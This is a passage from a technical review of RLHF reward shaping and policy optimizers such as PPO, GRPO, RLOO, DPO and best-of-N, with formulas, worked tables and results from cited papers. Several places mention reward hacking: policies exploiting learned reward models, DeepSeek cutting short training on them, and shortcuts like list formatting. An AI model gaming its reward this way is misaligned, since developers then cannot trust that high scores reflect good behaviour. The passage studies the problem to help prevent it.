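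There is little evidence that centering makes a reward model more accurate, as expected when accuracy depends only on the order of responses to the same prompt. *BaseReward* (2025), a study of reward models for images and text, tried weights from 0 to 0.1 for a similar penalty and left it out of the final recipe. Centering is still useful when a later step needs comparable scores. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley-Terry scores to small groups of attempts at the same software task and re-centers them after every fitting step, because only their relative values affect the final reward. It also penalises large scores, which keeps the score finite for an attempt that wins every comparison.

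### Rewards that level off

All the rules so far shift or stretch the reward scale. Reward shaping can also make it nonlinear, so that an extra point counts for less once a response is already good.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive such a curve from a definition of success. They call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response, which has probability σ(r − r_ref) under Bradley-Terry. They want the policy to favour responses in proportion to this probability, raised to the power 1/β. Since the ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(reward/β), the reward has to be the logarithm of the probability of being good:

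u = log σ(r − r_ref)

Suppose one response would beat the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With β = 1, the raw reward multiplies the odds of the second response against the first by 10, although a person would hardly notice the difference between them. The transformed reward multiplies those odds by only 1.01.

The transformation also helps combine goals. Suppose response A beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while B does so 45% of the time on one and 99% on the other. Their raw rewards add to the same total. Adding the transformed rewards multiplies the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so A becomes 1.8 times as likely relative to B. This assumes the judgments on the two qualities are independent.

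Wang and colleagues trained policies with PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For helpfulness, the reference reward was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt, and for harmlessness it came from stock refusals. Policies trained on the transformed reward had higher win rates than those trained on the raw reward at every level of divergence, according to two AI judges. These policies also used shortcuts less often, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

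In an ablation, centering the reward without bending it made no difference, as the theory predicts. Bending it without centering made results worse, because the curve then levels off at an arbitrary point for each prompt. For one prompt it may flatten while the responses are still poor, and for another it may have no effect.

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm and uses σ(r − r_ref) as the reward, averaged over one or more responses from the starting model. This reward, called Preference as Reward (PAR), always lies between 0 and 1, which keeps extreme scores from destabilizing the value function. The table shows how much reward a small improvement earns per point of raw score.

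| Lead over the reference | Raw | Log-sigmoid | Sigmoid (PAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both curves give the policy little extra reward for raising a score that is already very high. The log-sigmoid gives the most extra reward for improving poor responses, while PAR gives little for slightly improving a very poor one.

Fu and colleagues compared several rules by training Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the prompts. The next table gives length-corrected win rates against the starting model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge.

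| Reward | Win rate | Length relative to the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% | 2.2 |
| Running mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 0.03% | 3.5 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 3.4 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1.7 |
| Rescaled to between 0 and 1 by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1.3 |
| Sigmoid (PAR) | 70.8% | 1.3 |

Standardizing the reward, much as the systems of 2017 to 2019 did, failed completely. However, β was only 0.005 in all these runs, 6 to 20 times smaller than the values Ziegler and colleagues used for summaries with rewards of variance 1. The failure may therefore be due more to the weak KL penalty than to standardization.

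The same problem makes PAR's success harder to interpret. Rescaling rewards by their minimum and maximum is linear, yet it came within four points of PAR. If the raw scores span 20 points, dividing them by 20 has the same effect on the ideal policy as raising β from 0.005 to 0.1. In a separate test with raw rewards, Fu and colleagues found that raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Much of PAR's advantage could therefore come from the smaller scale rather than the shape of the curve. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for transforming the reward nonlinearly, because they compared policies at equal divergence.

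Fu and colleagues also tested PAR against raw rewards on four base models. With raw rewards, Gemma2-9B's win rate fell to zero after about 2,600 steps, while PAR stayed stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, an algorithm that has no value function and normalizes rewards within each group of responses. PAR did little to raise the win rate of the best checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). It mainly kept the policy good for longer, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

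### Pairs that lie close together

The size of a reward gap also depends on how the network represents the two responses. The final layer computes a response's score as w · h, where w is the layer's weights and h is the response's final vector. If the preferred and rejected responses have vectors h_w and h_l, the gap is w · (h_w − h_l), so the network needs large weights to separate the scores of two responses with almost the same vector. The layer can also add a constant to every score, but the constant cancels in every comparison, so training never changes it.

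Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, show that this distance also affects learning. For the final layer, the size of the update from one comparison is exactly

(1 − σ(Δ)) × ‖h_w − h_l‖

where Δ is the preferred response's lead and ‖h_w − h_l‖ is the distance between the two vectors. For the rest of the network, they prove only an upper bound of the same form, but measured updates also grew with distance among pairs with nearly equal errors. A refusal and a harmful answer lie far apart and produce a large update. Two programs that differ by one faulty line lie close together and produce a small one, even if the model ranks them wrongly.

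The correction, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by μ/‖h_w − h_l‖, where μ is a running average of the distance ‖h_w − h_l‖. If the average is 10, a pair at distance 2 gets a weight of 5 and a pair at distance 20 gets a weight of 0.5. Two pairs with equal errors then produce final-layer updates of the same size.

The table gives accuracy on RewardBench after training on 80,000 comparisons from each of two datasets. The overall figures are averages of the four categories. (The paper prints 75.2 for the plain Llama model on Unified-Feedback, but its category scores average 74.7.)

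| Base model and dataset | Overall, plain | Overall, NormBT | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.3 | 73.6 | 75.4 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 74.7 | 77.0 | 71.7 | 76.9 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.6 | 80.1 | 77.5 | 80.7 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.3 | 81.5 | 67.1 | 74.6 |

Most of the gain came from reasoning, where the paired responses were closest together. A penalty that pulls rewards toward zero left the first model's overall accuracy unchanged at 72.2, so controlling the overall level of the rewards did not solve the same problem. Removing the running average lowered accuracy to 67.8.

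NormBT could also amplify noise, because two responses may lie close together when they are equally good. Xie and colleagues argue that close pairs in well-curated datasets tend to be informative, but this may not hold for ordinary labels. On hard chat questions, the differences were within about half a point in all four settings. NormBT also chose better responses in best-of-n sampling with up to 402 candidates, but that test depends only on the order of the scores. The experiments did not include reinforcement learning, where changing the size of the gaps between scores would also change the effective strength of the KL penalty.

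## The choice of policy optimizer

Once the reward has a workable scale, a policy optimizer uses it to update the policy. The optimizer changed more often than any other part of the design. In 2017, the simulated robots trained with TRPO and the Atari agents with A2C. Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN in 2018. All three language systems used PPO, and many recent models use GRPO or avoid reinforcement learning by using DPO.

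### A reward that keeps changing

Christiano and colleagues note that once a reward model supplies the rewards, any reinforcement learning algorithm suited to the task can train the policy. But the reward function changes as new comparisons arrive, so they chose policy gradient methods, which had already worked on problems with changing rewards.

The main alternative is to learn the value of each action. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) defines the Q-function as the expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on. An agent that knows the best achievable Q-values takes the action with the highest one. But each Q-value sums rewards far into the future, so changing the reward model makes the learned values partly out of date.

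A policy gradient method changes the action probabilities directly, using fresh experience. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the usual estimate of the gradient:

g = E[ ∇ log π(a|s) · A ]

Here A is the advantage of action a in state s. The update makes an action more probable if it turned out better than expected and less probable if it turned out worse. The value function that predicts the expected outcome can also lag behind a changing reward, but this mostly adds noise to the updates, because the policy's own experience is still scored with the current reward.

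A2C (advantage actor-critic) applies this formula almost directly. The agent plays for a few steps and adds up the rewards. The advantage is that sum plus the value function's prediction for the rest of the game, minus the prediction it made before those steps.

TRPO, or trust region policy optimization, also limits how far each update can move the policy. The gradient is reliable only near the policy that gathered the experience. One oversized step can ruin a robot's gait, and the next batch of experience then comes from a robot that keeps falling over. TRPO maximises

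E[ (π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)) · A ]

subject to a cap on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this highly inefficient for large tasks, because every update requires solving a constrained optimization problem.

Christiano and colleagues kept the standard settings for both algorithms except for TRPO's entropy bonus. TRPO normally relies on its small steps to keep the policy exploring. But if the policy has already settled on one way of moving when the reward changes, it rarely tries the alternatives that would now earn more reward.

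### The switch to DQN

Ibarz and colleagues nevertheless chose a value-based method a year later, because they wanted to start from human demonstrations and an extension of DQN (deep Q-network) was designed for that. DQN trains a network to satisfy the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. It learns from a buffer of up to a million past steps. Recomputing the rewards for those steps with the current reward model, as described earlier, removed the most obvious problem with a changing reward.

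The table compares the scores Ibarz and colleagues got without demonstrations to those from 2017. They call the 2017 algorithm A3C, the asynchronous algorithm from which A2C derives.

| Game | DQN, 6,800 labels | A3C, 5,500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Breakout | 100 | 20 |
| Enduro | 1,600 | 0 |
| Pong | 19 | 20 |
| Qbert | 5,800 | 13,000 |
| Seaquest | 1,000 | 1,200 |

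Each algorithm clearly outscored the other in two games. With about half as many labels, DQN's score in Qbert rose to 7,800 while A3C's fell to 5,000, so some of these gaps are probably noise. The two systems also differed in other ways, such as the ensemble, so the comparison is a poor test of the optimizers. It does support the paper's more modest conclusion that reward learning works with two very different algorithms. Ibarz and colleagues also tried another value-based method, which predicts the whole distribution of future rewards instead of the average. This should have made the agent less sensitive to the reward's scale, but they could not get training to stabilise.

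### PPO step by step

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) keeps TRPO's idea of small steps but replaces the constraint with a simpler objective. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) appeared a few weeks after the paper by Christiano and colleagues. For a language model, one round works like this:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of every token.
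2. The reward model scores each response, and the program computes the KL penalty.
3. The value function predicts the reward still to come at each token, and the program uses these predictions to estimate each token's advantage.
4. The optimizer updates the policy and the value function, often in several passes over the same batch, then discards the batch.

Reusing a batch saves sampling time, but after the first update the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO tracks the change with the ratio w between a token's current probability and its recorded one. It then maximises

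E[ min( w·A, clip(w, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ) ]

where clip limits the ratio to the given range and ε is usually 0.2. The table works through five cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | w·A | Clipped version | Minimum | Effect on the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | Probability keeps rising |
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | No further push |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | Probability rises |
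| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | No further push |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | Probability falls |

Once a good token has become 20% more probable, or a bad one 20% less probable, the objective stops rewarding further change. When an update has moved a token's probability in the wrong direction, as in the third and fifth rows, taking the minimum keeps the gradient active, so later updates can reverse the change. Schulman and colleagues describe the result as a pessimistic bound on the unclipped objective. Clipping removes the incentive to move a ratio outside the range, but updates for other tokens can still push it there.

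The advantages in step 3 come from a method called generalized advantage estimation. It starts from the surprise at each token:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

The temporal-difference error at a token is the reward plus the change in predicted future reward. The token's advantage is the sum of its own error and all later errors, with the error k tokens later multiplied by (γλ)^k. Suppose a three-token response ends with a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the value function predicts 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 before the three tokens. The errors are then 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6.

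| λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.60 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

At λ = 0, the estimate depends entirely on the value function, so the second token gets a negative advantage if the prediction drops after it. At λ = 1, each advantage is the final reward minus the prediction before that token. This is noisier, but errors in the later predictions no longer affect it.

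### Fitting PPO to text

The language systems gave the reward model's score at the last token only. They charged the KL penalty, which keeps the policy near text the reward model can judge, at every token:

penaltyₜ = β log( π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / ρ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) )

The per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole response. Applying them token by token gives the optimizer information about where the policy departed from the reference model, while the score only rates the response as a whole.

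None of the three systems discounted the reward. The table shows how they otherwise ran PPO.

| | GPT-2 tasks, 2019 | Reddit summaries, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes | 2 million | 1 million | 256,000 |
| Responses per batch | 1,024 for style, 512 for summaries | 512 or 256, by model size | 512 |
| Passes over each batch | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Value function | Shares the policy's network | Separate network | Separate network |

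InstructGPT treated each response as one episode and trained on about 500 batches. It split each batch into eight parts and made one update on each, roughly 4,000 in total.

Stiennon and colleagues set λ to 0.95, which has a similar effect to discounting even though γ is 1. In a summary of 48 tokens, the value function's prediction error at the last token counts toward the first token's credit with a weight of 0.95⁴⁷, or about 0.09. The rest of the credit for early tokens must come through the value function's predictions. In a response of 1,000 tokens, this weight is practically zero, and a poor value function can badly distort the policy's updates.

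### A separate value network

Ziegler and colleagues built the value function into the policy's network. Stiennon and colleagues gave it a separate network, because early updates to an untrained value function can partly destroy what the policy learned in pretraining. In their ablation, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward than a shared one, as measured by the reward model rather than human judgment.

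Separation also let them start the value function as a copy of the reward model. This makes sense because the reward model scores a finished summary, while the value function predicts that score, minus the remaining KL penalties, from an unfinished one.

The value function was as large as the policy, which increased memory use. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days. Stiennon and colleagues list the time and cost of producing their final models as a limitation.

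### Mixing in pretraining text

InstructGPT exposed another problem. After training with PPO, the models did worse than GPT-3 on some public language benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues responded by mixing ordinary pretraining into the PPO updates, in a variant they call PPO-ptx. It maximises

E[ R(x, y) ] + γ_ptx E[ log π(x) ]

where R is the reward after the KL penalty, and the second average runs over text from GPT-3's pretraining data. (The paper writes γ for this coefficient, which has nothing to do with discounting.) For each small batch, the program computed both gradients and added them together. It used eight times as many pretraining examples as responses and set the coefficient to 27.8.

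This greatly reduced the losses on the benchmarks without lowering labellers' preference for the models. A stronger KL penalty was less effective because it reduced reward much more and never fully restored the benchmark scores. The KL penalty restrains the policy only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Those prompts are customers' requests, which draw on far less of what a language model knows than pretraining text does.

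### What a replication had to get right

PPO has many settings that papers mention briefly or not at all. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt the summarisation system of Stiennon and colleagues from scratch, using the open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They list more than 20 details, several of which concern the optimizer:

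- Dropout has to be off. It changes a token's probability from one run of the network to the next, so the ratio would differ from 1 before the policy had changed at all, and the KL penalty would be unreliable.
- A response needs an end-of-text token. The reward model learns to score text only at that token, and its outputs elsewhere are meaningless and almost always negative. A response that never ends therefore receives a fixed reward of −1.
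- The token that fills empty space in a batch must differ from the end-of-text token. Otherwise, supervised training ignores both and the model never learns to stop.
- The value function starts from the reward model, as in 2020. After training it acts like a reward model for individual tokens.
- The program shifts and rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

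The list also includes an optional step that divides the rewards by their standard deviation. This step led to shorter summaries that won less often, though the difference in win rate nearly vanished between summaries of equal length. The paper supports most of the other points with reasoning or OpenAI's published code instead of ablations, so its evidence that the combination works is stronger than its evidence about which parts are essential.

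The replication succeeded with the same untuned learning rate for every model. The policies improved with model size, and the largest beat human-written summaries nearly 80% of the time, as judged by GPT-3.5. But two of the four runs with the smallest model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats from the reference model. These runs earned more reward than the others, yet GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries less than 20% of the time, and some of their text had no spaces between words. PPO had increased the reward as intended, so the failure came from the reward model.

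### Does text need PPO?

PPO came to language models from control, where a policy starts random and acts for thousands of steps, and one bad update can ruin training. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) argues that text generation has few of these difficulties. A pretrained policy already writes well and puts most of its probability on a few plausible tokens. If the whole response counts as a single action, as in the bandit setting described earlier, it makes little sense to estimate a value for every partial response.

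The simplest policy gradient algorithm then suffices. Ronald Williams published REINFORCE in 1992. For text, its gradient is

(R(x, y) − b) ∇ log π(y|x)

where b is a baseline. The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so every token gets the same push. PPO differs in giving each token its own advantage.

A good baseline reduces noise in the gradient estimate. If every response to an easy prompt scores between 8 and 10, REINFORCE without a baseline raises the probability of all of them, and the advantage of the 10 emerges only after averaging over many samples. *Buy 4 REINFORCE Samples, Get a Baseline for Free!* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) suggests sampling k responses to each prompt and using the average reward of the others as the baseline for each response. This leave-one-out baseline (often called RLOO) doesn't bias the gradient because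 it doesn't depend on the response it applies to. It also cancels any constant that the reward model adds to the scores of all responses to a prompt.

Ahmadian and colleagues compared these methods on Reddit summaries and dialogue, using AI judges to measure win rates. REINFORCE with the leave-one-out baseline beat both PPO and DPO. In their PPO runs, clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, which suggests that updates were rarely large enough to need it. PPO also did best with λ at 1, where the value function serves only as a baseline.

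PPO's results depend heavily on tuning, so a weak PPO baseline may reflect the implementation more than the algorithm. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that PPO beat the alternatives tested on dialogue and programming once it used normalised advantages, large batches and a reference model that slowly followed the policy. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found PPO ahead of DPO by up to 2.5 points in mathematics and 1.2 in general tasks, though better preference data brought larger gains of up to 8 points. Both papers mainly defend PPO against methods that don't learn from fresh responses, so neither result answers the case for the leave-one-out baseline.

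A stronger reply is that a value function can help with long responses. In a solution of several thousand tokens, one wrong step may decide the outcome, and REINFORCE penalises the correct steps just as much. A good value function would show where the chance of success dropped. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) supports this view. It reached about 60 points on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, while a leading method without a value function reached 50 from the same 32-billion-parameter model. To reach that score, *VAPO* had to abandon the 2020 practice of starting the value function as a copy of the reward model. A reward model's outputs for unfinished text are unreliable, as the replication had also found, so the copy is a bad starting point when responses are long. *VAPO* instead first trains the value function on the outcomes of a fixed policy.

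### GRPO

DeepSeek's researchers took a route between PPO and REINFORCE. Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It keeps PPO's ratio and clipping but has no value function. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the advantage of each one is

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token in the response receives this advantage. GRPO also moves the KL penalty out of the reward and into the loss.

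Suppose four responses earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 0.71.

| Reward | Average of the other three | Leave-one-out advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.33 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.33 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

The leave-one-out advantage always equals the response's distance from the group mean multiplied by k/(k − 1), which is 4/3 here. Including a response in its own baseline therefore changes only the overall size of the update. The substantive difference between the two methods is that one divides by the standard deviation.

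Now suppose the rewards are 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49. The leave-one-out advantages shrink to 0.013, 0, 0 and −0.013, but the GRPO advantages stay the same as before. Because the size of GRPO's advantages doesn't depend on the reward's scale, the designer doesn't have to set that scale. But with a learned reward model, a gap of 0.01 may be pure error, and GRPO gives it as much weight as a clear difference. This is less of a danger when a program awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

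With such rewards, the division changes how much each prompt counts. If one response in eight is correct, the correct one gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. If four are correct, the advantages are 1 and −1. The division raises the total influence of the prompt with one correct answer from 44% to 66% of that of the evenly split prompt, so GRPO gives relatively more weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

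### What GRPO's successors corrected

Several papers from 2025 modified GRPO after problems emerged with long reasoning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* traced one problem to the way GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response. This spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over all its tokens, so each token in a 1,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a 100-token answer. Training therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO, removes this averaging and the division by the standard deviation, which makes it very close to the leave-one-out method with clipping.

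*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) made four changes:

- It raises the upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. An upper limit of 1.2 lets a token with a probability of 0.01 rise only to 0.012 before the push stops, which makes it hard for rare tokens to catch on.
- It drops prompts on which all responses are right or all are wrong, since every advantage is then zero, and samples others until the batch is full.
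- It averages the loss over all tokens in the batch instead of within each response first.
- It penalises overlong responses gradually as they approach the length limit.

DAPO also omits the KL penalty. These changes raised the score on the 2024 AIME from 30 with plain GRPO to 50. *VAPO* later outperformed DAPO, which has no value function.

In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025), Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team proposed a different ratio. The reward applies to the whole response, but GRPO computes and clips a ratio for each token, which adds noise that builds up over long responses. Their method, GSPO, uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of the token ratios. They report that it stabilised the training of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. In these models, a small update can change which parameters handle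 a token and so make its ratio jump. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to remove clipping.

### Choosing the best of N

Best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N responses, lets a designer use a reward model without training the policy or setting the reward's scale.

The method's divergence from the original model has a simple formula:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

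To see why, let u be the fraction of the model's responses that score below a given response. For an ordinary response, u is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. For the best of N responses, u has the density N uᴺ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average of log(N uᴺ⁻¹) under that density, which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. This formula assumes that no two responses tie. If ties are possible, it gives an upper bound.

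| N | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats |
| 16 | 1.84 nats |
| 64 | 3.17 nats |
| 2,048 | 6.63 nats |

Stiennon and colleagues tested best-of-N with up to 2,048 samples. When best-of-N and PPO reached the same average reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, though the paper does not include the data. PPO had moved further from the supervised model to reach that reward. Best-of-N needs no value function and no tuning, but each time a user wants one summary, they have to wait for the model to generate N.

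Developers can do the best-of-N sampling during training instead of at inference by fine-tuning the policy on the winning responses. Best-of-N also makes it easy to produce strong text for labeling. The comparisons used to train the final reward model in 2020 included summaries chosen from 8 to 512 candidates.

### Folding the reward model into the policy

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived DPO, which needs no separate reward model, from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Solved for the reward, that formula becomes:

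r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over all possible responses. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x)/ρ(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x)/ρ(y_l|x)) )

Minimising this loss trains the policy directly on human comparisons with ordinary supervised learning, so training needs no sampling, value function or advantage estimates.

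Huang and colleagues found that the implicit reward of a DPO policy predicted human choices in validation data less accurately than an ordinary reward model with the same base model, data order and learning rate. This held at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds. They suggest that DPO has the harder task because a reward model can raise a score by adjusting its final layer, while DPO must change the probabilities of many tokens. With β at 0.05, as in their test, a reward difference of one point requires the log ratios of the two responses to differ by 20 nats.

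The implicit rewards of both preferred and rejected responses also fell during training. The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the two rewards, so training can reduce it by making a preferred response less probable, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability must go to other responses, possibly ones no labeller has seen. A method that samples from the policy would score those responses and correct the drift, which DPO cannot do with a fixed dataset.

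The next table compares what each method has to hold in memory and learn from.

| Method | Networks | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, reference model, reward model, value function | Fresh responses |
| RLOO or GRPO | Policy, reference model, reward model | Several fresh responses per prompt |
| GRPO with checkable rewards and no KL penalty | Policy | Several fresh responses per prompt |
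| DPO | Policy, reference model | Labelled pairs, usually fixed |
| Best-of-N | Original model, reward model | None |

### Optimizers and rewards in recent models

Most public information about optimizers comes from developers of open-weight models, because the companies with the strongest closed models publish far less. In these accounts, no single method has replaced PPO. Meta trained Llama 3 (2024) over several rounds, using best-of-N to choose examples for supervised training and then applying DPO. The Allen Institute for AI trained Tülu 3 (2024) with DPO and then with PPO on checkable rewards. For Olmo 3 (2025), it kept DPO as an intermediate stage but used an improved version of GRPO for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has used GRPO since 2024, including for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, and Alibaba used it for Qwen3 before developing GSPO.

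The larger change is in the source of the reward. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025), a program checked final answers in mathematics and ran tests on code, and a second rule rewarded the correct format. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because policies tend to exploit them in long training runs and retraining them takes additional resources. When a program can mark the answer, there is no need for the comparison loss, the ensemble or a decision about how many samples to show a judge.

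Not every task uses checkable rewards, however. DeepSeek used learned reward models to train the full DeepSeek-R1 model to be helpful and harmless in ordinary conversation, but only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them led to reward hacking. DeepSeek-V3.2 scores general tasks with a generative reward model that follows a separate list of criteria for each prompt. Olmo 3 also uses a language model to judge open-ended chat.
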